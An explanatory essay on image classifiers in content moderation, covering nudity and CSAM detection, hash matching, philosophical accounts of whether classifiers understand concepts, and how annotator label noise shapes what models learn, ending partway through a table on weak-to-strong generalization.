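# Whether image classifiers understand what they label, and how far to trust them in content moderation

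## How image classifiers are trained and used in moderation

An image classifier is a computer model that gives an image a score for each category in a set, such as "cat" and "dog", or "pornography" and "safe for work". Social networks, file-storage services and other platforms use these models to check the images users upload for nudity, violence and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). People could not review everything that is uploaded, since Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, refers to billions of pieces of content on its platforms alone.

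Image classifiers learn categories from examples. Annotators label each image with a category, and a program trains the model on the labeled images, a method called supervised learning. No one gives the model a definition of a category such as nudity, so it is an open question whether a trained model has learned the concept or only something that tends to occur with the label. The answer matters when a platform uses the model's output to decide whether to remove a post, close an account or file a police report.

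### From photograph to flag

In 2016 Yahoo released a small classifier for pictures that are "not suitable for work" (NSFW) and published how its engineers had built it. The classifier, described in *open nsfw* (Mahadeokar, Farfade, Kamat and colleagues, 2016), is a network of fifty layers. If a user uploads a holiday picture from a beach, the network receives it as a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. The first layer multiplies the numbers in each small patch by sets of adjustable numbers, called weights, and adds up the results for each set. This produces maps of where simple patterns occur, such as edges or spots of one colour. Each later layer does the same with the maps from the layer before it, and so responds to larger and more complicated patterns. Researchers call the resulting pattern of internal activity a representation, the form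 in which the network encodes something about its input.

The last layer outputs a score between 0 and 1 for pornography. The sample run in Yahoo's notes produces a score of 0.14. According to the notes, an image that scores under 0.2 is very likely safe and one that scores over 0.8 is very likely pornographic, while developers must decide how to handle the scores in between. To turn the score into a decision, a platform sets a threshold above which the system flags an image. With the threshold at 0.8, a beach picture that scores 0.14 goes through without further review.

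A new network starts with random weights, so its scores mean nothing until it is trained. The training program feeds it an image and measures how far its score for the category the annotator chose falls short of 1. The usual measure, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that score. For an image labelled as pornography, a score of 0.14 gives a loss of 1.97, while a score of 0.9 gives a loss of only 0.11. The program then uses calculus to work out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this many times over all the training images, and the scores gradually come to agree with the labels.

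Yahoo's engineers took a common short cut. In the blog post that accompanied the release, Mahadeokar and Pesavento explain that they started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, mostly animals and everyday objects. They replaced the final layer, which had 1,000 outputs, with a layer that had two, and continued training on pictures that editors had labelled as NSFW or safe. They set the new layer's learning rate to five times that of the others. Much of what the model uses to detect pornography therefore probably comes from its earlier training on ImageNet.

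Four quantities describe how well such a system does. Precision is the share of flagged images that really belong to the category. Recall is the share of images in the category that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that it flags, and prevalence is the share of all uploaded images that belong to the category in the first place. Lowering the threshold catches more of the category and also more harmless pictures, so no setting is correct for everyone. Yahoo's notes advise developers to build a test set around their own definition of what is safe, plot recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and choose a point on the curve. (The words "really belong" hide a difficulty, since the only way to find out is to ask people again, and annotators disagree.)

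### Nudity detection since 1996

Early attempts at the problem used no training labels. In 1996, Forsyth and Fleck's *Identifying nude pictures* used hand-written rules to describe how a naked person appears in a picture. Skin gets its colour from blood and melanin, so it has a narrow range of hues, and it has little texture. A filter marked the pixels that fitted this description. If the marked regions covered at least 30% of the picture, the program searched them for long, straight shapes with nearly parallel edges, joined these into limbs, and tried to assemble the limbs into a pair of hips or shoulders, or into a trunk with two thighs. If it succeeded, it reported a naked person.

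Forsyth and Fleck tested the program on 565 nude pictures and 4,289 others. It flagged 43% of the nudes (its recall) and 4% of the rest. Nudes made up 57% of the pictures it flagged (its precision), but they put little weight on this figure because it depends on the proportion of nudes in the test. *Finding Naked People* (Fleck et al., 1996) reported 60% precision and 52% recall in a smaller trial with 138 nudes and 1,401 other pictures.

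An advantage of hand-written rules is that their mistakes are easy to explain. Wood, desert sand and animal fur passed the skin filter because they are the colour of skin, and the parallel edges in industrial scenes caused errors in the limb-finder. The program's limits are also easy to see, because its rules looked for skin-coloured limbs rather than nakedness itself. Forsyth and Fleck left distinguishing naked people from scantily clad ones to later work.

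Twenty years later, classifiers were learning from labelled images instead of following hand-written rules. When Yahoo released its classifier for "not safe for work" (NSFW) images at the end of September 2016, its engineers knew of no other open-source model for the task (The Register, 2016). They gave the network no rules about skin or limbs, but they did narrow its scope. In their notes, they describe the definition of NSFW as subjective and dependent on context, and the model covers only pornographic images, leaving out cartoons, sketches and graphic violence.

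By 2023, networks of this kind scored very well on their own test sets. The best of several networks compared in Akyon and Temizel's *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification* (2023) averaged about 95% precision and 95% recall over the five categories of one collection. The 1996 figures come from different pictures, so the gap between the two does not measure progress. Akyon and Temizel also found that collections label images differently. One uses "safe" and "adult", another uses "safe", "sexy" and "nude", and a third uses "porn", "normal", "sexy", "hentai" and "drawings". In the third, "sexy" includes explicit nudity as well as bikinis and lingerie, while in the second, which has a separate "nude" label, it excludes explicit nudity. Two networks trained on these two collections could each learn "sexy" correctly and still disagree about the same photograph.

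Commercial providers deal with this by splitting the concept into many smaller ones and publishing what each one covers. Hive's *Visual Moderation* documentation is a good specimen. The company's classifier has a number of "heads", which work like separate models that each answer one question about the picture. The main head sorts images into explicit, suggestive and neither:

- Visible genitals, buttocks or female nipples make a picture explicit. So do sex toys and textbook drawings of genitals.
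- Shirtless men, people in swimwear and kisses with visible tongue are suggestive.
- A kiss without tongue is neither, and the same goes for an unclothed toddler or a Barbie doll.

Other heads classify images as yes or no for sexual activity, female nudity, male nudity, underwear, cleavage and miniskirts. A head for "realistic" nudity excludes classical sculpture and medical diagrams, which the main head flags.

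Somebody at Hive had to decide each of these cases, and a score expresses the model's confidence that a picture meets Hive's definition. The heads are independent, so a picture can score 0.99 for "no sexual activity" and still score high for nudity. Each platform must combine the scores into its own rule. For a platform that allows swimwear, Hive gives the example of allowing pictures that score above 0.9 for both "suggestive" and "female swimwear", and flagging all other pictures that score above 0.9 for "suggestive". Read literally, this rule also allows a picture of a couple groping each other at the pool, because it exempts any suggestive picture that also scores above 0.9 for female swimwear.

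Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* that a conventional classifier, which has a fixed list of categories, needs retraining when a platform forbids something new. They propose using a vision-language model instead. Such a model is trained on images and text together, and can answer questions about an image or apply a written instruction to it. The platform gives the model the image along with its policy, the written rules that say what the platform forbids. To show how much the results depend on the policy, Piao and colleagues applied five different policies to the same set of images. The share of images that broke the rules ranged from zero under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which forbids even a couple's embrace.

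*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent model of this type from the chip maker NVIDIA. The model takes a picture, any accompanying text and a policy written in ordinary prose, and returns "safe" or "unsafe", with a list of the violated categories on request. It can also write out its reasoning before the verdict, which takes longer and does not consistently improve accuracy. NVIDIA's own annotators labelled real photographs for the training set, and the model was again trained by supervised learning, though the answer it learns to produce is now text. Meta's newer moderation tools are also based on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

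### Matching known images

Platforms also use hash matching, which people easily confuse with classifiers because companies describe the two side by side. Hash matching compares an upload's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of known forbidden images. For CSAM, OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind* recommends "perceptual" hashes, which can still match a file that has been resized or compressed. Lists of hashes come from bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of child exploitation. The Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study* explains that NCMEC analysts look at the files and label them by type of content and the child's estimated age before the files are hashed.

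A hash match also relies on a human judgement, but one about that same picture or a near copy. It doesn't require a concept of abuse, and it cannot catch an image that is not yet on a list. A trained classifier or a vision-language model given a policy can catch an image nobody has seen before. Both do this by applying what people decided about other pictures, so it matters whether their concept of abuse is correct.

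Known material makes up most of what companies report. Jasper (2022), in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, put it at about 90% of the imagery Google reported. Google uses classifiers to find the rest, which its *What is CSAM?* calls "never-before-seen" material. It is hard to tell whether the known share has grown since, because Brooks (2026), in *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*, gives only a combined figure for hash matching and machine learning, which together found 99.57% of the content Google reported in the second half of 2025.

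A moderation tool can list a category that it doesn't apply to images. OpenAI's free moderation model for developers, for example, has a category for sexual content involving minors, but that category works only on text, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). The model can score a photograph as "sexual", but it has no image category for the age of the people in it. OpenAI warns developers in its child-safety guide not to use the model in place of dedicated CSAM detection.

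### From flag to penalty

The consequences of a flag depend on the category and the platform. A developer who uses OpenAI's moderation model can block the picture, send it to a person for review, take action against the account, or put obstacles in the way of a repeat offender. Google has published its process for CSAM, which involves more steps. A hash match or a classifier flags a file, and if the image is new, a person reviews it before Google acts. Google removes confirmed material and reports it to NCMEC, as US law requires. The report may contain the image and information that identifies the user, and NCMEC can pass it on to police forces around the world. Google may also review the rest of the account. Depending on what it finds, it warns the user, restricts some services or disables the account, and the user can appeal twice. According to Jasper, Google made over one million reports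 and suspended about 270,000 accounts in the first half of 2022.

In March 2026, Meta announced that newer AI systems would take on repetitive reviews of graphic content once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives examples of decisions that people will still make, including final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts and decisions about reports to law enforcement. The examples do not include the initial decision to disable an account.

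Language models have already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which cites the *Financial Times*. For some types of content, the company expects them to handle 90% of tasks by the end of 2026. Employees complained to the *Guardian* that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up, according to Dupré (2026) in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, since average performance across all content can improve while mistakes increase in a few languages or a few kinds of picture.

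## Deciding what would count as understanding a concept

Meta's comparison with its human reviewers counts right and wrong verdicts. More counting can't show whether a system that sorts pictures well understands what it is sorting without a definition of "understand". Philosophers have proposed several definitions, mostly with animals and people in mind. A classifier can meet one and fail another, so each needs its own test.

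### Sorting and drawing conclusions

The least demanding standard is that a model understands a category if it reliably tells members from non-members, but too many other things meet that standard. As Brandom (2018) points out in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, iron sorts its surroundings into two kinds by rusting in some and not in others, yet we don't credit iron with concepts. Pigeons are more comparable to image classifiers. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable reported in 1976 that pigeons could sort photographs with trees in them from photographs without, which is the same task a classifier performs. Nelson (2020), in *What Frege asked Alex the parrot*, quotes Allen and Hauser's reply that a person can learn to pick the distributors out of a heap of car-engine parts by their shape without having the concept of a distributor.

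In Brandom's best-known example, someone trains a parrot to squawk "That's red" in just the circumstances in which a person would say so. The parrot picks out red things as well as a person does, but Brandom denies that it has the concept of red, because it draws no conclusions from its squawk. A person who calls a thing red knows that it is therefore coloured and can't be green all over. Brandom takes the idea from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who held that words describe things, rather than merely label them, only because they "locate these objects in a space of implications".

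To show what a mere label is like, Brandom imagines a wand with a light that goes on when it points at something "grivey". Its owner finds that cats and doorknobs are grivey but dogs and window shades are not. The owner might learn to apply the label infallibly and still have no idea what "grivey" meant. Coloured stickers on boxes in an attic are equally uninformative. They describe the boxes only once the owner of the house explains that red means throw away, green means keep and yellow means sort again.

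On Brandom's view, a label is still only a label even if, as an engineer might reply, the system learned it or assembled it from many smaller features, the way a deep network assembles "pornography" from edges and textures.

Yahoo's classifier gives each picture a score for pornography and a score for safe. The two scores always add up to 1 because of the arithmetic of the last layer, which the engineers chose. A high score for pornography therefore guarantees a low score for safe, but this isn't evidence that the classifier infers one from the other, because the same would be true if the categories were "grivey" and "not grivey".

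In a moderation system, the platform's rules rather than the model determine whether a flag leads to removal or review. Brandom makes a similar point in *Tales of the Mighty Dead* about a parrot that squawks when it sees something red. The squawk means nothing to the parrot, but people can infer from it that something red is nearby, as they would from a measuring instrument. A moderator who accepts this should treat a flag as an instrument reading rather than as the testimony of a colleague who has looked at the picture and could defend the verdict. The moderator should then ask how accurate the classifier has been on similar pictures.

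The same book retells Sellars's story of John, who sells ties. John can tell green from blue until electric lights are installed in the shop and he starts calling blue ties green. Once he learns of his mistake, he stops trusting his eyes indoors and says only that a tie "looks green". He can do this because he knows something about lamps and ties besides the colour he is inclined to report. A classifier's score of 0.5 resembles John's caution, but it need not come from that kind of knowledge. The model can just as well output 0.95 for a kind of picture that it classifies very badly.

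Many people find Brandom's standard too high because it makes concepts depend on language, and so seems to deny them to animals and infants. Brandom writes that anyone who wants to credit animals, infants and complicated computer programs with concepts may count labels as concepts of a sort, provided they don't then assume the abilities that come with describing. This is a fair answer to a dispute over the word "concept", but it doesn't show that creatures without language can only label. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp gives the example of a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but a third dog always as a threat. The first dog seems to combine ideas of particular dogs with ideas of what they are to it, without words.

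Nelson accepts Brandom's standard for the sake of argument and claims that a real parrot met it. Irene Pepperberg worked for thirty years with Alex, an African grey parrot, who learned labels for objects, colours, shapes and numbers. Nelson thinks the colour labels are weak evidence of understanding, but the number labels are considerably stronger. The logician Gottlob Frege observed that nobody can say how many there are of something without knowing what to count, since the same deck is one pack or fifty-two cards. Alex therefore had to connect a number with a kind of thing. In initial tests, he gave the right number for groups of up to six 78.9% of the time.

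Pepperberg also tested Alex in reverse, giving him a number and asking the colour of the group of that size on a mixed tray. He was right 87.9% of the time. Alex could both apply number words and use them, whereas some children can answer "how many marbles?" but fail when asked to hand over that many. When asked for the colour of a group of five that wasn't there, he answered "none", which nobody had taught him to do.

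A sceptic can reply that Alex grasped too few connections to count as having concepts. It is hard to say how many would be enough, and Brandom himself allows that grasping a concept is a matter of degree. For someone judging a moderation model, the useful part is the method of asking for the label and then asking something that only a user of the concept could answer, such as whether there is a person in the picture. A vision-language model can take this test because it answers questions, but a classifier with a fixed list of outputs can hardly be tested beyond checking that its categories don't contradict each other.

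### Being about the right thing

In 2017 London's Metropolitan Police was using software to search suspects' phones and computers for incriminating pictures. The software was quite good at finding drugs, guns and money but confused naked bodies with sand dunes, according to PetaPixel's *UK Police Have a Porn-Spotting AI That Gets Confused by Desert Photos* (2017). Mark Stokes, the force's head of digital forensics, complained that a lot of people have deserts as screen savers, as Gizmodo reported. (The force has not given up on the idea. In April 2026 it was trialling AI that grades child abuse imagery, with human oversight, according to the OECD's *Metropolitan Police Trials AI to Identify Child Abuse Victims Faster* (2026).)

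Everyone would call the dunes a mistake, but it is hard to say why they are one. According to a simple theory of meaning, an inner state stands for whatever causes it. Cummins's *Covariance II* lists two immediate problems for this theory: some things that are not cats cause the "cat" symbol, and some cats don't. A moderator would call these false positives and misses. The theory cannot count anything as a false positive. If a detector fires at horses, and also at cows on dark nights, the theory implies that it stands for "horse or cow on a dark night", so its response to the cow is correct. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement with an "or" in it.

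The police software might have had an inner state that meant "naked body", in which case that state misrepresented the dunes. The state might equally have meant "naked body or dune", or "smooth, curved, skin-coloured surface", and either would be true of the dunes. Measuring what the state correlates with cannot decide between these meanings, because it correlates with all of them. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this objection to a line of research that compares the inner states of different models and concludes that the models represent the same reality.

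A photograph adds another candidate for what a classifier's internal state means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* raises the question of why a brain state should mean "dog" when the image of a dog on the retina also causes it, and more directly. An image classifier receives only pixels, so its state might well mean "picture that resembles the ones people labelled as nude". That could be good enough for a platform that bans explicit pictures of every kind, but it is not good enough for one that allows paintings or must tell a photograph of a real person from a generated image.

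One possible solution is to count only what causes the state in good conditions. This excludes cows at night, because darkness is a bad condition for seeing anything, but it doesn't exclude deserts, which can be photographed clearly.

Appealing to function works better. The height of the mercury in a glass tube depends on air pressure as well as temperature, so the same tube could serve as a gauge for either. It indicates temperature if that is its function. Fred Dretske extended this idea to learning. In his account, a teacher trains a learner until some inner state responds to real dogs and not to foxes or stuffed dogs. The state has then acquired the function of responding to dogs, and any later response to something else is an error. This is almost a description of supervised learning, with annotators as the teacher. Landau and Keren point to a related view of Nicholas Shea's, on which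 learning from feedback can give states a function even in a system that never evolved, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) calls the training of language models a form of artificial selection. On such a view, flagging the dunes was an error because the software's job was to find indecent images.

Fodor had two objections. He doubted that anyone could say where learning stops and use begins. This is a real difficulty with children but a small one with classifiers, since engineers stop adjusting the weights on a known date. (A platform that keeps retraining its model on the outcome of appeals brings the difficulty back.)

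His other objection is harder to answer. Suppose a learner sees a fox the day after training ends and takes it for a dog. The same fox would have set off the same state the day before. Why say that the learner acquired "dog" and is now wrong, when "dog or fox" fits everything that happened in training? If a training set contains thousands of nudes and no deserts, then "nude" and "nude or dune" fit it equally well. An engineer will answer that if a dune had come up, an annotator would have labelled it safe and the training program would have corrected the weights. That is true, but it relies on what the annotator had in mind, and Dretske was trying to explain where meaning comes from without assuming a mind whose thoughts already have meaning.

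This matters less for moderation than for the philosophy of mind. In moderation, it is fine for a flag to get its meaning from people, as a stop sign does, and a platform's policy is enough to make a flagged photo of a dune a false positive. But calling the flag an error then means only that the model's output doesn't match the policy. It gives no reason to think that the model has the policy's concept and misapplied it in this case.

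Fodor's own solution was that cows set off the "horse" state only because horses do. If horses stopped setting it off, cows would too, but if cows stopped, horses would still set it off. Dunes might depend on bodies in the same way. Or bodies and dunes might both set off the detector because they are smooth, curved and skin-coloured, with neither depending on the other, and then it is better described as a detector of such surfaces. One problem with the theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it gives no meaning to a word for two minerals that people cannot tell apart, since neither mineral's link to the word is the basic one. The theory still suggests a practical check, which is to collect harmless pictures that share the suspected look and forbidden pictures that lack it, and see which ones the model flags.

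### Abstracting from examples

A different tradition starts from the question of how people get from particular examples to a general idea. John Locke and other empiricists held that the mind does this by abstraction, leaving out whatever the examples don't share, but they struggled to say how. Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley made fun of this and proposed that people reason with one particular triangle and let it stand for the rest. That left unexplained how the mind chooses a suitable triangle, an ability David Hume put down to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

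In *Empiricism without Magic*, Buckner (2018) argues that convolutional networks, such as Yahoo's, do what Locke was trying to describe. Their main difficulty is nuisance variation, the engineers' term for differences in size, position and angle that have nothing to do with the category. A chair seen from the front has little in common, pixel for pixel, with the same chair seen from behind. Buckner treats each picture as a point in a space where similar pictures lie close together. At the level of pixels, the categories are tangled like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. Each layer of the network transforms the space a little, until the sheets are flat enough to separate.

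Pooling helps with this by combining a layer's outputs from neighbouring places. Suppose the outputs for a vertical edge at four adjacent positions are 0, 0.9, 0 and 0, and the pooling step keeps only the largest, 0.9. If the edge moves one position to the right, the outputs become 0, 0, 0.9 and 0, and the result is still 0.9. The network still detects the edge but loses its exact position. After many layers of this, it can respond to a chair in much the same way from many angles. For this it needs only a region of the space where chairs end up, not a picture of a general chair, and Buckner thinks this is the sensible reading of Locke's triangle.

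The test has two parts. A classifier should give a nude photograph the same label after someone crops, shrinks, rotates or brightens it, but the label should change if someone adds a swimsuit and keeps the pose, the beach and the light the same. A model that passes only the first part may be ignoring whether the person is clothed.

Buckner says that networks form categories of their own. Although his title may suggest otherwise, he does not try to show that they have concepts in Frege's sense, which require agreement between people and an objective standard of correctness. A platform needs that standard because its policy is supposed to apply to every user in the same way. A network could be very good at abstraction and still form a clear, stable category that differs slightly from the one in the rules.

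The whole approach also faces an objection that Edmund Husserl made to the empiricists, that similarity presupposes concepts and so cannot produce them. Any two things are alike in some respect. A red triangle resembles a red square in colour and a green triangle in shape, so grouping it with either one requires having already picked out colour or shape as the respect to compare. If a further resemblance is supposed to explain that choice, the same question arises again, and so on without end.

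In supervised learning, the annotators stop this regress by grouping the red triangle with the green one, and training pushes the network towards whatever features reproduce that grouping. The objection is stronger for concepts of objects. Someone with the concept of a person can tell one person from two and recognise the same person in the next picture. A region of similar pictures isn't enough for either task, because it only measures how person-like a picture is. If a clothed family poses in front of a painted nude, the whole picture may get a high score, but the score doesn't show that the nudity is in the painting. Counting the people and identifying which of them is undressed would be a reasonable test here, as counting was for Alex.

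### Having part of a concept

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, proposes something between having a concept and lacking it. A functional concept proxy is whatever in a network plays the same causal roles as a concept within a certain set of tasks, but fails to do so in some task outside that set. It is a stand-in, like a colleague who votes for an absent committee member but doesn't take over the rest of that person's work. The definition is deliberately broad, and Boge grants that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", though its designers put it there, whereas deep networks develop proxies by themselves.

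Boge has two reasons for not calling these proxies concepts. The first is that concepts can grow by connecting with other concepts. A biology student may start out knowing only that epigenetics sounds like genetics, and later connect it with diabetes and antibiotics. Boge doubts that a network trained to minimise a single measure of error can do the same. The second is that some of the connections networks do make are senseless, such as those in a network that generated pictures of bedrooms but had parts that produced greyish-violet smudges. He exposes a proxy by changing the task slightly and looking for connections that are missing or absurd.

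This definition suits moderation because it replaces a yes-or-no question with one about range. Yahoo's engineers identified part of their classifier's boundary when they left cartoons and sketches out of its scope. But the definition gives no method for finding the rest of that boundary before a model crosses it. People also misapply concepts they have, so showing that a model has only a proxy takes more than a single failure; it takes a pattern of failures that someone with the concept would not make. Boge also expected the case for real concepts to get stronger as models learned from several kinds of input. Vision-language models now learn from both images and text, so his objections apply less strongly to them than to the classifiers he mostly had in mind.

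Boge's other reason is that there is little evidence that networks are conscious. He names John Searle among the philosophers who hold that nothing can be about anything unless consciousness is involved somewhere. In Searle's best-known argument, the Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese uses a rulebook to look up the Chinese characters passed in to him and choose which characters to pass back. People outside believe they are talking to a Chinese speaker, yet he understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. But Searle assumes from the start that the man's answers are right, so his argument gives no reason to expect more wrong removals from a classifier than from a person. Someone who accepts the argument can still use a classifier that has been shown to be accurate, and its errors have to be measured even if the argument is wrong.

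Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, goes after a more common assumption. People use concepts to recognise things, the reasoning goes, and networks now recognise the same things, so networks must have learned the same concepts. He replies that there is more than one way to do the job. A network that separates sweaters from shoes could use four kinds of feature, and each has a plausible counterpart in nudity detection:

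- It could use what defines the class, such as the shape of a sweater. For nudity this would be uncovered genitals.
- It could use cues that people also rely on, such as shoelaces. For nudity this might be a bed or a certain pose.
- It could use cues that are reliable but that people ignore, such as a texture typical of sweaters. For nudity this might be the fine grain of skin.
- It could use accidents of the data set, such as a background. For nudity this might be the watermark of a pornographic website.

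All four can give the same result on ordinary pictures, so a high test score doesn't show which one a model uses. The results differ when the cue and the category don't occur together, as in a medical photograph or a holiday snap with the wrong watermark.

Freiesleben thinks networks learn more than accidents of their training data, because engineers routinely adapt a network trained for one task to another, as Yahoo did with a network trained on ImageNet. But he thinks classifiers must also use something that people don't, because changes too small for people to notice can make them mistake a panda for a gibbon. He speculates that people probably lack far more of the concepts useful for pure prediction than they have. He also says that to support a claim that part of a network represents a concept, researchers must show that the part becomes active when the concept applies and that removing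 or altering it changes the predictions that depend on the concept. Researchers who look inside networks often show only the first.

A cue that people ignore can still be useful. If skin texture identifies nudity better than anything a moderator would notice, a platform may want its classifier to use it. But problems arise when a user appeals, because nobody can explain the decision in terms of the rule. They also arise when the pictures change and the cue stops working, because nobody knew the classifier relied on it.

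### Tests for a moderation model

For each criterion, the table gives a test that a platform could run on a model, using nudity as the example. A model can pass some tests and fail others, and the failures to expect depend on which ones it passes.

| Criterion | Observable test | Moderation failure to expect if the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable sorting | Compare its verdicts with people's on new pictures from the platform's own uploads | Wrong removals and missed violations among ordinary pictures |
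| Drawing conclusions | Ask what follows from the label: is there a person in the picture, and what is the person wearing? | Verdicts that contradict each other, such as nudity in a picture with nobody in it |
| Knowing when to hold back | Show it unfamiliar kinds of picture and see whether it passes them to a person | High scores, and automatic penalties, for pictures it cannot judge |
| Being about the right thing | Show it harmless pictures that share the suspected look, and forbidden ones that lack it | The same harmless scene, such as a desert, flagged for user after user |
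| Abstraction | Crop, rotate and relight a picture, then change only the clothing | Banned pictures that get through after a small edit, or swimwear removed as nudity |
| Concept of an object | Ask how many people there are and which of them is undressed | A family photograph removed because of a painting on the wall |
| More than a proxy | Change the task slightly, for example from photographs to drawings | Good results in testing, then a sudden drop when users or rules change |
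| Using the features that define the category | Separate the usual cues from the category, as in medical photographs | Decisions that nobody can justify on appeal, and errors when a cue stops working |
| Conscious understanding | No test of verdicts can settle it | None that follows from the lack of consciousness alone |

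## Working out what human labels can and cannot teach

According to one argument, most of these tests are unnecessary. Supervised learning rewards a classifier only for agreeing with its annotators, and training adjusts every weight to bring the output closer to their labels. The model therefore can't learn any distinction that the annotators didn't make, and a nudity classifier is a compressed record of how some people labeled some pictures. If this is right, we need to ask only whether the annotators understood nudity, not whether the model does.

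The starting point is sound. Cotra, in *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, describes training as a search through possible programs for one that scores well on a set of examples. For image classification, the score can be as simple as 1 if the program picks the label a person gave and 0 if it doesn't. Nothing in that score refers to bodies or clothing. But the conclusion also needs the first two of the claims below, and people who are more hopeful about classifiers tend to add the last:

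- A model cannot be more accurate than its labels.
- A model cannot draw distinctions that its labels lack.
- A model that matches the labels has the concept.

None of these claims is true in general. The claim about accuracy is still the most useful to a moderator, because it is wrong when annotators make random mistakes and understates the problem when most of them make the same mistake.

### The score that minimises the loss

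Suppose many annotators look at a photograph of a woman breastfeeding. A share p of them label it "sexual" and the rest label it "safe". If the model gives "sexual" a score of q, it gives "safe" a score of 1 − q, and its average loss over all the labels (the negative logarithm of the score for each annotator's choice) is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is negative when q is below p, zero when they are equal and positive when q is above p, so the loss is lowest at q = p. If 60% of the annotators chose "sexual", the average loss is 0.673 for a score of 0.6, 0.693 for a score of 0.5 and 0.984 for a score of 0.9. A model that gives the majority's answer a score near 1 therefore does worse than one whose score matches the annotators' split.

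The same holds for any number of categories. If a share p_k of annotators choose category k and the model gives it a score of q_k, the average loss is

−Σ p_k ln q_k = −Σ p_k ln p_k + Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

The first sum on the right measures how much the annotators disagree, which the model cannot change. The last sum is never negative, and it is zero only when every q_k equals p_k. So this loss, called cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's output matches the annotators' distribution of labels given the picture. What the picture really shows enters the formula only through its effect on the annotators.

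This strongly supports the argument, but it describes an ideal case. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, would expect scores to approach the annotators' distribution only for a very large network with unlimited data. Most training sets also have only one label per picture, so a network can estimate the split among annotators only by pooling pictures it represents similarly.

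Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, published the full spread of people's labels for each test picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way did not show the same uncertainty as people. Training on the full spread removed this difference and also improved results on pictures unlike those in the training set.

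### Models that beat their labels

If annotators sorting images into ten classes pick the right class 40% of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over the other nine, each wrong class gets about 6.7% of the labels. A model that has learned this distribution perfectly gives the right class a score of 0.40 and each wrong class about 0.07, so its top answer is always right, even though most of its training labels were wrong.

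Now suppose that a platform allows breastfeeding photographs but 60% of its annotators label them "sexual". The labels are again right 40% of the time, but this time the model's top answer is "sexual" for every such photograph, so it is always wrong. A user whose picture went to a randomly chosen annotator would have a 40% chance of a correct decision.

The platform's other choices can reduce this problem or make it worse. Yahoo's notes call a picture very likely pornographic at a score of 0.8, so a platform that used that threshold would let through these photographs, which score 0.6. Majority voting raises the scores. If five annotators label each photograph independently and the platform trains only on the majority's answer, the share labelled "sexual" rises from 60% to 68%, and it approaches 100% as the number of annotators grows. With enough annotators, the model learns to give near-certain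 scores to pictures that people disagreed about. Majority votes reduce random errors but do not fix biases that annotators share, as Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*.

Image classifiers can learn well despite many random labelling errors, but they need more correctly labelled examples as the proportion of errors rises. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added up to 100 randomly labelled pictures of handwritten digits for each correctly labelled one. With 100, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 by chance, but a small convolutional network still identified 91% of new digits. With ten random labels for each clean one, a larger network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. To get 90% of the digits right, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random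 ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that favoured one wrong class over the others. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was about as common as the right one, which matches the calculated tipping point. But in all these experiments, the chance of a wrong label depended at most on the picture's class, whereas human errors usually depend on the individual picture too. Annotators may label nearly every beach photograph correctly but get most breastfeeding photographs wrong. Their average accuracy on safe pictures can then look excellent even though the labels for breastfeeding photographs are past the tipping point.

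Nakkiran and Bansal tested what happens when labelling errors affect only one kind of picture. They relabelled CIFAR-10 with two categories, "animal" and "object", changed the label of 30% of the cats to "object", and trained a network until it fitted every training label. Since 70% of the cats were still labelled "animal", an ideal model's top answer for a new cat would always be "animal". The real network labelled roughly 30% of new cats "object", so its answers resembled those of one annotator picked at random rather than the majority. The effect went away when they stopped training early, so whether labelling errors average out depends on the training as well as on the labels.

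Labels can also come from a weaker model, which makes it possible to control their quality. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, using weak models as stand-ins for the people. In their vision experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, and the students were two networks from the DINO family, which had learned from images without labels. They trained only a new final layer for each student, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 ImageNet pictures, and tested the result on 10,000 others. AlexNet's own accuracy was 56.6%.

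| Student | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Accuracy with correct labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
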